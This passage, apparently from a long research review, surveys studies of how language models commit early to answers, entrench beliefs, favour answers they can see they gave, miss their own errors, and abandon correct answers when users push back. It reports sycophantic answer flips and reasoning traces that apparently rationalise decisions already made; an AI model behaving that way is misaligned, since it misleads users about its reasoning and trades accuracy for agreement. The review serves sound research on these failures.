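Scalena and colleagues then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces by up to 5 in either direction. When they changed a fifth of the numbers up to the boundary, the answer stayed the same in 61% of runs, compared with 95% when they changed a fifth of the numbers after it. When they changed half the numbers, the answer stayed the same in 27% of runs for changes up to the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

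The comparison is somewhat biased against the later text. When the researchers damaged the later part, the model could still read the intact earlier part. But when they damaged the earlier part, they also removed everything after it, so the model had no intact copy of the working and no chance to repair the damage. The result shows that the text up to the boundary is usually enough to determine the answer, but not that the model would have ignored a real correction later on.

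### Easy and hard questions

Models settle on an answer earliest when they could have answered the question without reasoning. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared probes and forced answering with a language model that read the trace and judged whether the trace had reached an answer. They call reasoning performative when the final answer can be read from the model's internal state but not yet from the text.

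They tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B on MMLU, where many questions require only recall, and on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond. On MMLU, the probe could often predict the final answer from the start of the trace, long before the reader could. On GPQA Diamond, the probe and the reader both started near chance and improved together. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the gap between the benchmarks was smaller, with differences of 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions its written reasoning partly lagged behind a decision it had already made.

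Two of DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces illustrate the difference. Asked what "New World Order" meant, the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and then went through all four options three times. The probe's probability for the final answer was above 90% before the trace began and stayed there throughout. The other question was about the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe first predicted the answer that would be right in Python 2, with a probability that reached 90%. At step 38, the model noted the difference between the two versions in its trace, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

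Some expressions of doubt are genuine. In 215 of 522 MMLU traces, the probe's confidence stayed at 90% or more throughout. Backtracking, reconsiderations and sudden realisations made up 2.0% of the steps in these traces and 4.5% in the others. But Boppana and colleagues found no consistent link between when doubt appeared in a trace and when the probe's prediction shifted.

Scalena and colleagues concluded that when a model commits to an answer depends more on the model's family than on the question's difficulty, which seems to contradict *Reasoning Theater*. But they left out every trace in which the model could already answer correctly without reasoning. That removed many of the questions on which Boppana and colleagues found the most performative reasoning, so the effect of difficulty was harder to detect.

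A probe can detect some of a model's decisions before the model writes any reasoning. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied whether two small reasoning models would call a tool, such as a search function, or reply directly. A probe could distinguish the two outcomes well before the reasoning began, and its early prediction matched its prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time.

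The researchers then shifted the models' activations towards or away from calling a tool. At the strongest settings, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the decisions, depending on the model, the test and the direction. A shift taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed none. In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool was a volume control. The unmodified model explained that it couldn't play music. After the shift, the model noted the same mismatch in its reasoning trace, but justified the imposed choice by treating the volume control as if it could play the song, and set the volume to 100.

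### When early settling does harm

If the early answer is right, further reasoning only adds time. Boppana and colleagues stopped DeepSeek-R1's traces once the probe's confidence reached 95% and took the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, this preserved 97% of the original accuracy with 68% fewer tokens. Most of the early answers were therefore as good as the ones the model would have reached later.

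Stopping too soon loses the remaining 3%, and the Python question shows how a later step can be worth waiting for. A wrong early answer is more serious when the model doesn't reconsider it, because the text that follows can make it look well tested. If the model had settled on an answer before its first pass through the options, three passes are not three independent checks. A reader who treats a long trace as a sign of reliability will then be too confident, and the error may carry into later turns of the conversation.

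### Predictable changes of belief

On many questions nobody knows the right answer, so accuracy can't reveal whether a model has clung to its first opinion. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use a property of rational belief instead. If someone expects to be more confident tomorrow, they already have a reason to be more confident today. A rational reasoner's belief may change a great deal in response to new arguments, but the starting belief alone should not predict the direction. If b is the starting belief, expressed as a probability, and Δb is the change, then for every value p:

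E[Δb | b = p] = 0

This is the martingale property. To test it, He and colleagues fit a straight line to many pairs of starting beliefs and changes:

Δb = β₀ + β₁ × b + error

The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. Suppose beliefs of 0.8 move to 0.88 on average and beliefs of 0.2 move to 0.12. The changes are +0.08 and −0.08, so the slope is (0.08 + 0.08) / (0.8 − 0.2), or about 0.27. For a rational reasoner, the expected slope is zero. He et al. call a positive slope belief entrenchment, because high beliefs tend to rise and low ones to fall. A negative slope means beliefs tend to move towards the middle.

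Six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 (all old by late 2026), forecast events, judged opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a scientific paper. GPT-4o estimated the belief expressed at each step of their reasoning. Its estimates correlated well with those of two human readers (0.88 and 0.72).

With step-by-step reasoning, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, prompt and task had a positive score. The average score was 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for opinions. These scores are for a single step of reasoning. If beliefs kept moving away from 50% at the average rate for opinions, a belief of 60% would reach about 66% after five steps, without any new evidence.

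A positive score shows that something is wrong with either the starting belief or the change, but not which. The reasoning may still have improved the belief. For example, a model that starts at 60% on claims that are true 90% of the time ought to become more confident, and its score would then be positive too. Where the outcome is known, accuracy can help to show whether the starting belief or the change was at fault.

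He and colleagues measured the accuracy of forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Combinations of model and prompt with a Martingale Score near zero did slightly better than 0.25, and those near 0.04 did worse. This suggests that entrenchment harms forecasts, but some of the prompts told the model to stick to its first opinion, and that instruction could reduce accuracy in other ways. For paper reviews, the researchers did not establish a link between entrenchment and accuracy, and they suggest that acceptance decisions are too noisy a standard. For opinions, there was no correct answer to compare with.

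Telling a model to challenge its first opinion made little difference overall. The average entrenchment score was 0.072 with a prompt to think critically, 0.075 with no special prompt, and 0.082 with a prompt to defend the initial view. The uncertainty in each average was larger than the differences between them. When two copies of the same model debated each other, entrenchment was not significant in any of the forecasting tests, but scores were positive in all 18 paper-review tests.

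## Why a model favours an answer it can see it gave

An experimenter can remove a language model's first answer from the transcript and ask it to decide again as if for the first time. This isn't possible with people, because they remember what they have just chosen. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) used such edits in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* to measure how a visible first answer affects the second.

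### The same answer, shown or hidden

Most of their results come from Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google. Each question asked for a city's latitude and offered two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The wrong option was 50% above or below the true value, and Gemma chose correctly about three quarters of the time.

A second message then offered Gemma advice and a chance to change its answer. The message described another language model, supposedly trained on the same data, with a stated accuracy on such questions that ranged from 50% (chance) to 100% across conditions. The researchers invented this model, so they could make its answer agree with Gemma's, contradict it, or read "xx", which gave no advice. They also either left Gemma's first answer in the transcript or replaced it with "xx". Gemma answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 resulting conditions, at temperature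 1. The table shows the percentage of second answers that differed from the first. The 12% figure is estimated from the other averages.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the first answer | 85.0 | 39.2 |
| None | about 12 | 0 |
| Agrees with the first answer | close to 0 | 0 |
| Average | 32.5 | 13.1 |

When a model gets no advice and can't see its first answer, it changes that answer only because of random sampling and small differences in the prompt. When the first answer was visible, no answers changed in 12,000 trials.

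Keeping an answer in this way doesn't make a model less accurate, because a second draw from the same probabilities is no more likely to be right than the first. The harm is to the model's confidence and its use of advice. Kumaran and colleagues calculated confidence from Gemma's scores for the two options, after adjusting the scores so that confidence roughly matched accuracy. When Gemma received no advice, its final confidence was almost exactly right on average if its first answer was hidden, but 0.21 too high on a scale from 0 to 1 if the answer was visible. Seeing the answer should not have raised Gemma's confidence, because the answer came from knowledge the model already had.

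The researchers call this choice-supportive bias, a term from psychology. It means that a model is more confident in an answer, and less likely to change it, because it can see that it chose that answer earlier.

### What the controls exclude

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma kept its answers just by copying the letter in the transcript, regardless of the question or whose answer it was. They switched to a task Gemma could always do, saying which of two numbers is even. Gemma changed the visible answer in 8.8% of trials when it was its own correct one and in 74.5% when they had replaced that with the wrong one, so it must have taken the question into account.

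This control rules out pure copying, but Gemma still kept the planted error in a quarter of the trials. Advice that supported the error may explain some of these, since the average covers every kind of advice. The control also gives little evidence about hard questions, where a model that has no good way to work out the answer may rely more on the letter it is shown.

A second possibility was that models give more weight to information in the context than to what they learned in training. Gemma would then favour its visible answer because it was in the context, while the latitude of Ban Pa Sak had to come from training. To test this, the researchers invented cities with four-letter names and put 400 of them in the prompt with their latitudes, so the latitudes were in the context whether or not Gemma's answer was shown. Gemma changed its answer in 33.2% of trials when its first answer was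 hidden and 17.2% when it was shown. This gap was not significantly different from the one for real cities.

In the last control, the message said that the first answer came from another language model of similar size, and the bias disappeared. Gemma changed the answer in 31.3% of trials when it was hidden and 33.2% when it was shown, not a significant difference. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from a drive for self-consistency rather than from anchoring on any answer shown.

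A rational reasoner would do the opposite, because another model's answer is at least some new evidence, while one's own earlier answer is none. But besides changing the author's name, the prompt in this control added a warning that the other model's accuracy was unknown. The original prompt had no such warning about Gemma's own answer, so the warning may explain some of the difference.

### How far advice should move a model

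With its first answer hidden, Gemma gave way to contrary advice 85% of the time. Whether that is too often depends on how good the advice was and how sure Gemma had been. Let p be the model's confidence in its first answer and a the accuracy of the adviser. There are only two options, so an adviser who contradicts a correct answer must be wrong, which happens with probability 1 − a. Bayes' rule then gives the new confidence:

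p′ = p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

Suppose the model is 80% confident and the contrary advice is 70% accurate. The numerator is 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.24, and the other term in the denominator is 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14, so the new confidence is 0.24 / 0.38, or about 0.63. The model should be less sure but keep its answer. If the same adviser had agreed, the model's confidence should have risen to 0.56 / 0.62, or about 0.90.

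Kumaran and colleagues compared each change in Gemma's confidence with the change this rule requires. With the first answer hidden, contrary advice moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have, while supporting advice moved it 1.10 times as far. In the example, a fall 2.58 times the correct size would take the confidence from 0.80 to about 0.37, and the model would switch to the other answer. The ratio is a rough summary, because it grows very large when the correct change is small and is undefined for 50% advice, where the correct change is zero.

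The confidence at which Gemma switched is easier to interpret. By the formula, p′ is one half when p equals a, so a model should change its answer only if the adviser's accuracy is higher than the model's confidence. The table compares this rule with the confidence below which Gemma changed its answer more than half the time when that answer was hidden.

| Stated accuracy of the contrary advice | Confidence below which a model should switch | Confidence below which Gemma usually switched |
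|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.96 |

Advice that is 50% accurate is no better than chance and should not have changed Gemma's answers, but it usually did when Gemma's confidence was 77% or lower. Gemma treated advice labelled 70% accurate as if it were 96% accurate. The switch was also abrupt, with Gemma nearly always changing its answer when its confidence was below the threshold and nearly always keeping it when its confidence was above.

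Any hint in the invitation to change the answer that the answer was wrong can't explain much of Gemma's reaction, because the same invitation without advice left its confidence where it should be. The formula also assumes that the two models make mistakes independently, but the message said they had trained on the same data. Overlapping mistakes would make Gemma's reaction look worse. If, in the example, both models were wrong together five percentage points more often than independence implies, the correct confidence after contrary advice would be 0.68 instead of 0.63.

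Gemma also gave contrary advice too much weight when its first answer was visible. After subtracting the average boost from seeing the answer, Kumaran and colleagues found that the advice shifted Gemma's confidence twice as far as it should have. The boost raises confidence in the first answer and the overreaction lowers it, so a model with both errors can look reasonably balanced. With contrary advice, Gemma's final confidence in its first answer was on average 0.30 too low when the answer was hidden and only 0.09 too high when it was shown.

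The same experiment thus produces both stubbornness and excessive doubt. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the doubt comes from training on human preferences, which may teach models to defer, but they did not test a model without such training. They also point out that ordinary sycophancy should make a model overreact to agreement as well, but Gemma hardly did.

### Other models and newer tests

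Three other models showed the bias. Dashes mark values that the researchers could not calculate, because OpenAI's interface did not give them o1-preview's scores.

| Model | Average fall in changes of mind when the answer is shown (points) | Changes under contrary advice, hidden (%) | Changes under contrary advice, shown (%) | Overreaction to contrary advice, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0 | 39.2 | 2.58 |
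| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8 | 39.2 | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9 | 83.8 | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8 | 36.2 | – |

GPT-4o differed from the other models. With no advice, it changed its answer 35.2% of the time when that answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible, but contrary advice overturned the visible answer nearly as often as the hidden one. Seeing its own answer may therefore make a model keep it when there is no advice, but have little effect when the advice disagrees. The result for o1-preview shows that a reasoning model can have the bias too, though the test used only 150 questions per condition.

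All four models are old by late 2026, and the task is far from ordinary use. Each answer was a single letter with no explanation, and the adviser came with an exact accuracy rating, which real advisers never have. The pattern extends beyond questions about latitude, however. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a statistical model to Gemma's behaviour on four-option trivia questions, using its initial confidence, the advice, and whether it could see its first answer. The fitted model also predicted Gemma's behaviour on school mathematics well.

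A test on a 2026 model casts doubt on whether it matters that the model wrote the answer itself. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B, with its thinking mode off, four-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The model first wrote a few sentences of reasoning and an answer. Ni then showed it a note in which another participant named a wrong option, with or without a persuasive but false argument. Before the note, the model saw either nothing, its own worked answer as its previous turn, or the same text presented as another participant's solution.

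Showing the model a correct worked answer removed most of the effect of the bare note and about half the effect of the false argument, and it made little difference whose answer it was. Showing the model its own wrong answer also made it less likely to correct the mistake. When the note named the right option, the model corrected itself in 80% of cases if shown no earlier answer, but in only 23% if shown its wrong one.

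Ni agrees with Kumaran and colleagues that a visible answer is hard to revise, but they disagree about whether it matters who wrote it. This may be because Ni's models saw worked solutions, while Gemma, the model Kumaran and colleagues tested, saw only a single letter. The reasons in a worked solution are equally good whoever wrote them. A letter comes with no reasons, so the only evidence for it is its source, and Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the other source was of unknown quality. Ni also cites a 2026 experiment in which a planted derivation protected a correct answer but a bare value did not. That result fits the idea that reasons are much of what makes an answer hard to revise, but it fits less well with Gemma's tendency to keep a bare letter.

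Ni cites earlier work with Zou on the kind of agents that companies now run in teams. Hiding an agent's own answer nearly doubled how often it adopted a majority's wrong answer. This is close to Gemma's increase from 39.2% to 85.0%.

To find how a model represents its earlier answer, Armstrong subtracted the model's activations after an inserted "No" from those after an inserted "Yes". The resulting direction was similar enough across topics for Armstrong to use one average per model. In the 19 instruction-tuned models, removing this average direction from a band of layers left at most 15% of the first answer's effect on the answer to the second question. Removing a random direction left at least 75%, so the effect depends on the specific direction removed.

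A tendency to agree with itself does not fully explain why a model favours an answer it can see it gave. In three instruction-tuned models, a push in the "Yes" direction moved the second answer towards "No" for 14% to 49% of the questions, and in a later version of Qwen3-4B it did so for 96%. Armstrong never attributed the inserted answer to anyone else, so the experiment can't show whether authorship matters.

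If seeing its own answer makes a model more confident without giving it new evidence, asking the model how sure it is will not reveal that the added confidence is unfounded. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about the confidence models express in words.

### The self-correction blind spot

Kumaran and colleagues studied questions on which Gemma was often unsure. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, studied plain mistakes, many in questions that any of the models could answer. Tsui put the same wrong answer, such as that 1 + 1 is 3, either in the user's message with the question or at the start of the model's own reply. The model then replied to the user or could continue the reply it had been given. In Tsui's illustration, the model corrects the user at some length but leaves its own error uncorrected and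 ends its turn.

The self-correction blind spot is the share of its corrections that a model loses when the error is in its own reply:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct final answer | error in the model's reply) / P(correct final answer | error in the user's message)

Claude Sonnet 4, for example, reached the right answer to school arithmetic problems 97.4% of the time when the user had made the error and 65.5% of the time when the error was in its own reply. Its blind spot on these problems is the relative drop between those two rates, 1 − 0.655/0.974, or about 33%. It is not the share of its own errors that the model misses.

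Across 14 open models without reasoning traces, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. The table shows the average percentage of correct final answers on the three sets of questions. For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Questions | Error in user's message | Error in model's reply | Error in model's reply, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions with a wrong answer | 91.0 | 49.9 | 95.7 |
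| School arithmetic with an error in the working | 88.1 | 18.3 | 79.6 |
| Harder mathematics with real model errors | 62.0 | 20.0 | 50.4 |

"Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. "But" and "However" helped less. The models could evidently correct most of these errors, but did not until prompted. But every item in the test contained an error, so "Wait" could only help. In ordinary use it would also follow correct answers, and a similar prompt made many right answers wrong in the study by d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro.

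The models varied widely around this average. On the trivial questions, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6% of the errors in its own reply, while Qwen3-32B with reasoning switched off corrected 0.4%. Commercial models also had the blind spot, at least in mid-2025. It averaged 52.5% for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.

Errors that researchers insert may also differ from those a model makes itself. Tsui therefore took mistakes that three small models had made and left uncorrected, and showed them to the same models in a user's message. The models then reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases. Tsui treats this as a minimum for the share of errors the models had the knowledge to catch. The true share may be even lower, because a model can also reach the right answer by solving the problem afresh, without noticing the error. These small models seem unable to recognise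 most of the mistakes they make, whether the mistakes appear in their own answers or in a user's message.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers a reason for this, the Error Depth Hypothesis. According to the hypothesis, stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which resist correction, while weaker models make shallow errors that are easy to fix. This could explain why self-correction so often fails, but not the blind spot itself, since an error is equally deep whether it appears in the model's reply or the user's message.

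### Missing corrections in training text

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples used to train models as assistants. These are mostly polished answers, so they rarely show a mistake being made and then corrected. Tsui counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hmm" in eight datasets. The typical example contained none in five ordinary datasets, but 30 in one large collection of text written by reasoning models and 170 in another. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because reasoning traces are much longer and words such as "But" have many uses besides correction.

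A training experiment gives better evidence. Tsui trained Llama-3.1-8B on 5,306 short reasoning traces that include corrections, and its blind spot shrank by 76%. On the arithmetic problems, the share of errors it corrected in its own replies rose from 1.9% to 36.3%. More than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so the model seems to have picked up a general habit of correcting itself. Part of the improvement arises because the blind spot is measured relative to how often the model corrects the user's errors, and the trained model did this less often on two of the three sets. On the trivial questions, the share of the user's errors it corrected fell from 79.7% to 67.8%. But the gains on its own errors were much larger than these losses.

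Reasoning models fit the explanation as well. Their blind spot was small, and for some it was slightly negative, which means they corrected their own errors more often than the user's. Qwen3-32B can run with or without a reasoning trace. With an error in its own reply, it averaged 4.5% correct final answers without the trace and 89.4% with it. (Reasoning models can still fail to recover when researchers insert irrelevant thoughts at the start of a trace, so they have not solved the wider problem.)

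Tsui also found part of the mechanism in two small models. The activations after an error differed in a consistent direction depending on whether the error was in the user's message or the model's reply. Shifting them towards the user's side made the models correct more of their own errors, even on question sets that Tsui had not used to find the direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the correction rate on arithmetic rose from 1.9% to as much as 31.4%, about half the rate for errors in the user's message. "Wait" hardly moved the activations in this direction, so it must work in a different way.

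### The spectral account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, propose a mathematical explanation. They treat an error as a small disturbance in the model's internal state and ask whether it grows or fades as the model goes on writing. A matrix J at each step describes how a disturbance before the step changes the state after it. Multiplying the matrices for all T steps gives:

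F = J₁ × J₂ × … × J_T

The spectral radius ρ is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of F, the factors by which F stretches certain special directions. If ρ is below 1, repeated application of F makes every disturbance fade. If it is above 1, at least one disturbance grows. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They also claim that a word such as "Wait" triggers correction if the relative size of the disturbance it causes, κ, is above a threshold:

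κ > (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

The theory can't explain Tsui's results, which it is meant to explain. It says that the model's own error is a disturbance that spreads from inside, whereas a user's error arrives as ordinary text, but Tsui inserted both errors as ordinary text. In normal use, too, the model's written errors return to it as text.

The threshold fails for models with the blind spot, which are the ones it is meant to explain. Petrova and Vejsiu report ρ = 1.31 for one such Llama model, which makes the threshold about −0.13. Since κ can't be negative, any word should trigger correction. They acknowledge that the formula is empty when ρ is 1 or more. To show that it accounts for "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, but under their theory a model with that value has no blind spot to remove. They also derive in their proof that κ must be below the threshold, but then state the reverse in words.

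The measurements Petrova and Vejsiu report don't offer much support either. They give 64.5% as the average blind spot of their four text models before any correction, but their figures for the four are 64.2%, 61.5%, 9.8% and 7.4%, which average 35.7%. The 64.5% is identical to Tsui's average for 14 models. They also argue that teaching self-correction requires reinforcement learning and that supervised training can't do it, but Tsui's training on 5,306 traces was supervised. The strict version of their theorem, which covers only error-free examples, does agree with Tsui.

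The best-supported cause of the blind spot is a lack of corrections in training, although this has been tested directly on only one small model. The internal direction that Tsui found is a plausible part of the mechanism. The spectral account is still a conjecture.

### Authorship or a new turn

Both lines of work find that a model responds differently to the same words when they appear as its own. Gemma kept a letter labelled as its own answer but not one labelled as another model's, and Tsui's models corrected the user's errors but not the same errors in their own replies. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends that a model review its work in a separate session, where the work appears as someone else's text. The paper presents the link to the blind spot as a hypothesis and does not measure it.

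The two effects are probably different, however. The choice-supportive bias affects both right and wrong answers, and it affects the model's confidence even when nobody suggests an alternative. The blind spot concerns only errors that the model could correct. Tsui found little or no blind spot in most reasoning models, but o1-preview, which is a reasoning model, had a larger choice-supportive bias than GPT-4o. More corrections in the training text may therefore remove the blind spot without removing the choice-supportive bias.

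Tsui's comparison also changes more than who appears to have made the error. The model has to begin a new reply when the error is in the user's message, and a user who writes that 1 + 1 is 3 seems to invite a comment. If the error is in the model's own reply, the model can stop there because the answer looks complete, though adding "Wait" removes that option. Tsui acknowledges that the design can't separate the speaker from the position in the conversation, and therefore refers to conversational role instead of authorship.

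The planted errors in the two studies suggest that an error's position has a large effect on whether a model corrects it. Gemma changed 74.5% of the wrong answers that Kumaran and colleagues had attributed to it about which number was even. Tsui's models corrected 49.9% of the errors planted in their own replies to equally easy questions. In both cases the error looked like the model's own, but Gemma received a new message asking for a final answer, while Tsui's models had to correct the error within the same reply. The studies used different models, and Gemma also received advice, so the comparison is only suggestive. A cleaner test would leave the error in the model's reply and vary only whether a neutral request for a final answer follows it.

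## When a challenge makes a model change its answer

Many models give up a correct answer when a user merely asks "Are you sure?", even though a model that favours its own earlier answers should be hard to persuade. An answer flip is a change of answer after a challenge that contains no new evidence.

### Corrections and losses

A model that changes its answer when challenged may correct a mistake or replace a correct answer with a wrong one. In a hypothetical example, two models each answer 100 questions, and a user then challenges every answer.

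| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers before the challenge | 60 | 60 |
| Answers changed | 20 | 20 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 18 | 2 |
| Right answers abandoned | 2 | 18 |
| Right answers after the challenge | 76 | 44 |

Both models have a flip rate of 20%, but the challenge makes A much more accurate and B much less accurate. A flip rate may also include changes from one wrong answer to another, which don't affect accuracy.

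Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gives a rule for when a challenge helps. Let a be the model's accuracy before the challenge, c the share of its wrong answers that it corrects, and k the share of its right answers that it abandons. Then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

A challenge raises a model's accuracy only if its initial accuracy, a, is below c / (c + k), where c is the share of its wrong answers that it corrects and k is the share of its right answers that it abandons. If a model corrects 30% of its wrong answers and abandons 10% of its right ones, a challenge raises its accuracy if it starts below 75% and lowers it if it starts above 75%, because a more accurate model has more right answers to abandon.

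*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) uses a stricter standard, counting a correction as rational updating only if the model has received relevant evidence. A correction after just "Are you sure?" would not qualify, even though the user ends up with the right answer.

### "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong!"

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models 200 mathematics and reasoning questions. They replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" in one copy of the conversation and "You are wrong!" in another.

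| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?": corrected / abandoned | Right afterwards | "You are wrong!": corrected / abandoned | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 7 / 2 | 174 | 11 / 14 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 6 / 72 | 67 | 11 / 30 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 10 / 9 | 132 | 11 / 93 | 49 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 12 / 6 | 79 | 18 / 14 | 77 |

GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were almost equally accurate at first, but they differed in which challenge made them abandon more right answers. GPT-5.2 abandoned 54% of its right answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 23% when told it was wrong, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned 7% and 71%. Llama 4 Scout became more accurate after both challenges, but mainly because it had so many wrong answers to correct. After "Are you sure?", it was hardly more likely to correct a wrong answer (9%) than to abandon a right one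 (8%).

Saadat and Nemzer did not include a neutral follow-up, so some of the smaller changes may be random variation between runs. They also labelled each reply to the follow-up as correct or incorrect, with no category for a reply that apologised without giving a new answer. All four models are old by late 2026.

*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested neutral follow-ups as well as objections. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, first answered 119 of 200 quiz questions correctly. When the user then wrote only "Again, briefly", the model corrected 4 of its 81 wrong answers and abandoned 12 of its 119 right ones. When the user instead objected without offering an alternative, it corrected 12 and abandoned 71, so most of the lost right answers were due to the objection rather than to answering a second time.

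Tran also had the user state an answer without saying that the model was wrong. The model corrected 57 of its 81 errors (70%) when the user stated the right answer, and abandoned 77 of its 119 right answers (65%) when the user stated a plausible wrong one. It changed its answer at similar rates whether the suggestion was right or wrong.

Models also differ in which kinds of challenge change their answers. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, asked eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google whether the narrators of 240 short stories had acted wrongly. They compared each conversation containing a challenge with an otherwise identical one without it. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user mildly disputed the verdict. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the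 increase was 13 points for the confident opinion and 22 for the mild dispute.

Across ten of the models, the ranking by sensitivity to opinions barely correlated with the ranking by sensitivity to disputes. The two rankings agreed more when the models had to answer "yes" or "no", so part of the difference depends on the answer format. A test that uses one kind of challenge and one answer format can't show which model is steadier in general.

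### Arguments for a wrong answer

A user who disagrees may also give reasons. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep a right answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. They instructed a model to defend a wrong option on an MMLU question, without hedging, in up to ten sentences. In a new session, the same model answered the question normally. If it answered correctly, the researchers showed it the argument and asked what the correct answer was "given this new reasoning".

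In a second version, the researchers added a note that the reasoning was "produced by you in a separate earlier session" in response to the same question. The model had written the argument, but only because they had told it which option to defend. The note left out that instruction, which made it look as if the model had once reached the opposite conclusion by itself.

| Model | Questions that qualified (%) | Flips, no author named (%) | Flips, attributed to the model (%) |
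|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59 | 97.3 | 97.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80 | 75.8 | 80.4 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 78 | 64.3 | 83.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81 | 39.3 | 54.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 89 | 23.4 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 87 | 23.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 83 | 17.5 | 20.3 |

A question qualified if the model answered it correctly and wrote at least one argument against that answer, so the first column is a rough guide to accuracy. The least accurate model flipped most, but accuracy is otherwise a poor predictor. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.5-35B qualified on 80% and 83% of the questions, yet their flip rates were 75.8% and 17.5%. Accuracy measures whether the right option came first, but not how far ahead it was or how strongly a confident paragraph in its context affects the model's answer.

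The note raised the flip rate of every model, by 7.1 points on average. This supports Kumaran and colleagues' view that authorship matters, but here it made models less likely to keep the answer they had just given. Some of the increase may be reasonable, because if a model really had reached a different answer to the same question before, that would be a sign that its current answer was unreliable.

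The flip rate also varied by subject. Averaged over all the models, it was 20.9% for elementary mathematics, where a model can check an argument by calculating, and 80.8% for moral disputes. The length of the argument made little difference on average.

Nikeghbal and colleagues wanted to separate the effect of an argument from social pressure, but their prompt asked for the answer "given this new reasoning", which still hints that the answer should change. They also switched off the models' reasoning and tested only answers that were initially right, so the results don't show whether the models that changed their answers most often would also be the most likely to accept a good argument against a wrong answer.

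### Repeated challenges

*Modeling and Predicting Multi-Turn Answer Instability in Large Language Models* (He, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2025) tested models by repeating "Think again", "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong" for nine turns after their first answer. On mathematical word problems, the accuracy of Gemini 1.5 Flash fell from 40.7% to 30.1% at its lowest with "Think again", and from 41.0% to 29.1% with "You are wrong". Repeating the question itself nine times instead changed accuracy by at most 2.8 percentage points.

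They modelled the process as a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. With a, c and k as before:

accuracy after the next challenge = a × (1 − k) + (1 − a) × c

After many challenges, accuracy settles at c / (c + k), which is Lee's break-even point, regardless of the starting accuracy. Suppose each challenge corrects 5% of the wrong answers (c) and overturns 10% of the right ones (k). A model that starts at 80% accuracy falls to 73%, then 67%, and eventually to 33%, while one that starts at 10% rises towards the same 33%.

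The researchers did see accuracy rise slightly where it started very low. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of extremely hard questions, GPT-4.1 nano started at about 10% and gained roughly 2 points. They suggest the gain came from random switching rather than better reasoning, since a model that guesses will also replace some wrong answers with right ones.

The long-run figures are extrapolations. For Gemini 1.5 Flash with "Are you sure?", the chain predicted an eventual accuracy of 25.8%, but the lowest accuracy measured in ten turns was 36.4%. The chain assumes that every right answer is equally likely to flip, whereas loosely held answers probably flip first, leaving the firmer ones. The models in these tests were also small or old, and they had to reply with a single letter, which left no room to check their answers. In a separate test, Claude 3.5 Haiku could reason step by step, and each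 challenge came with a reworded version of the question. Its accuracy still fell from 80.4% to 50.0% when the challenge was "You are wrong".

### Training on human approval

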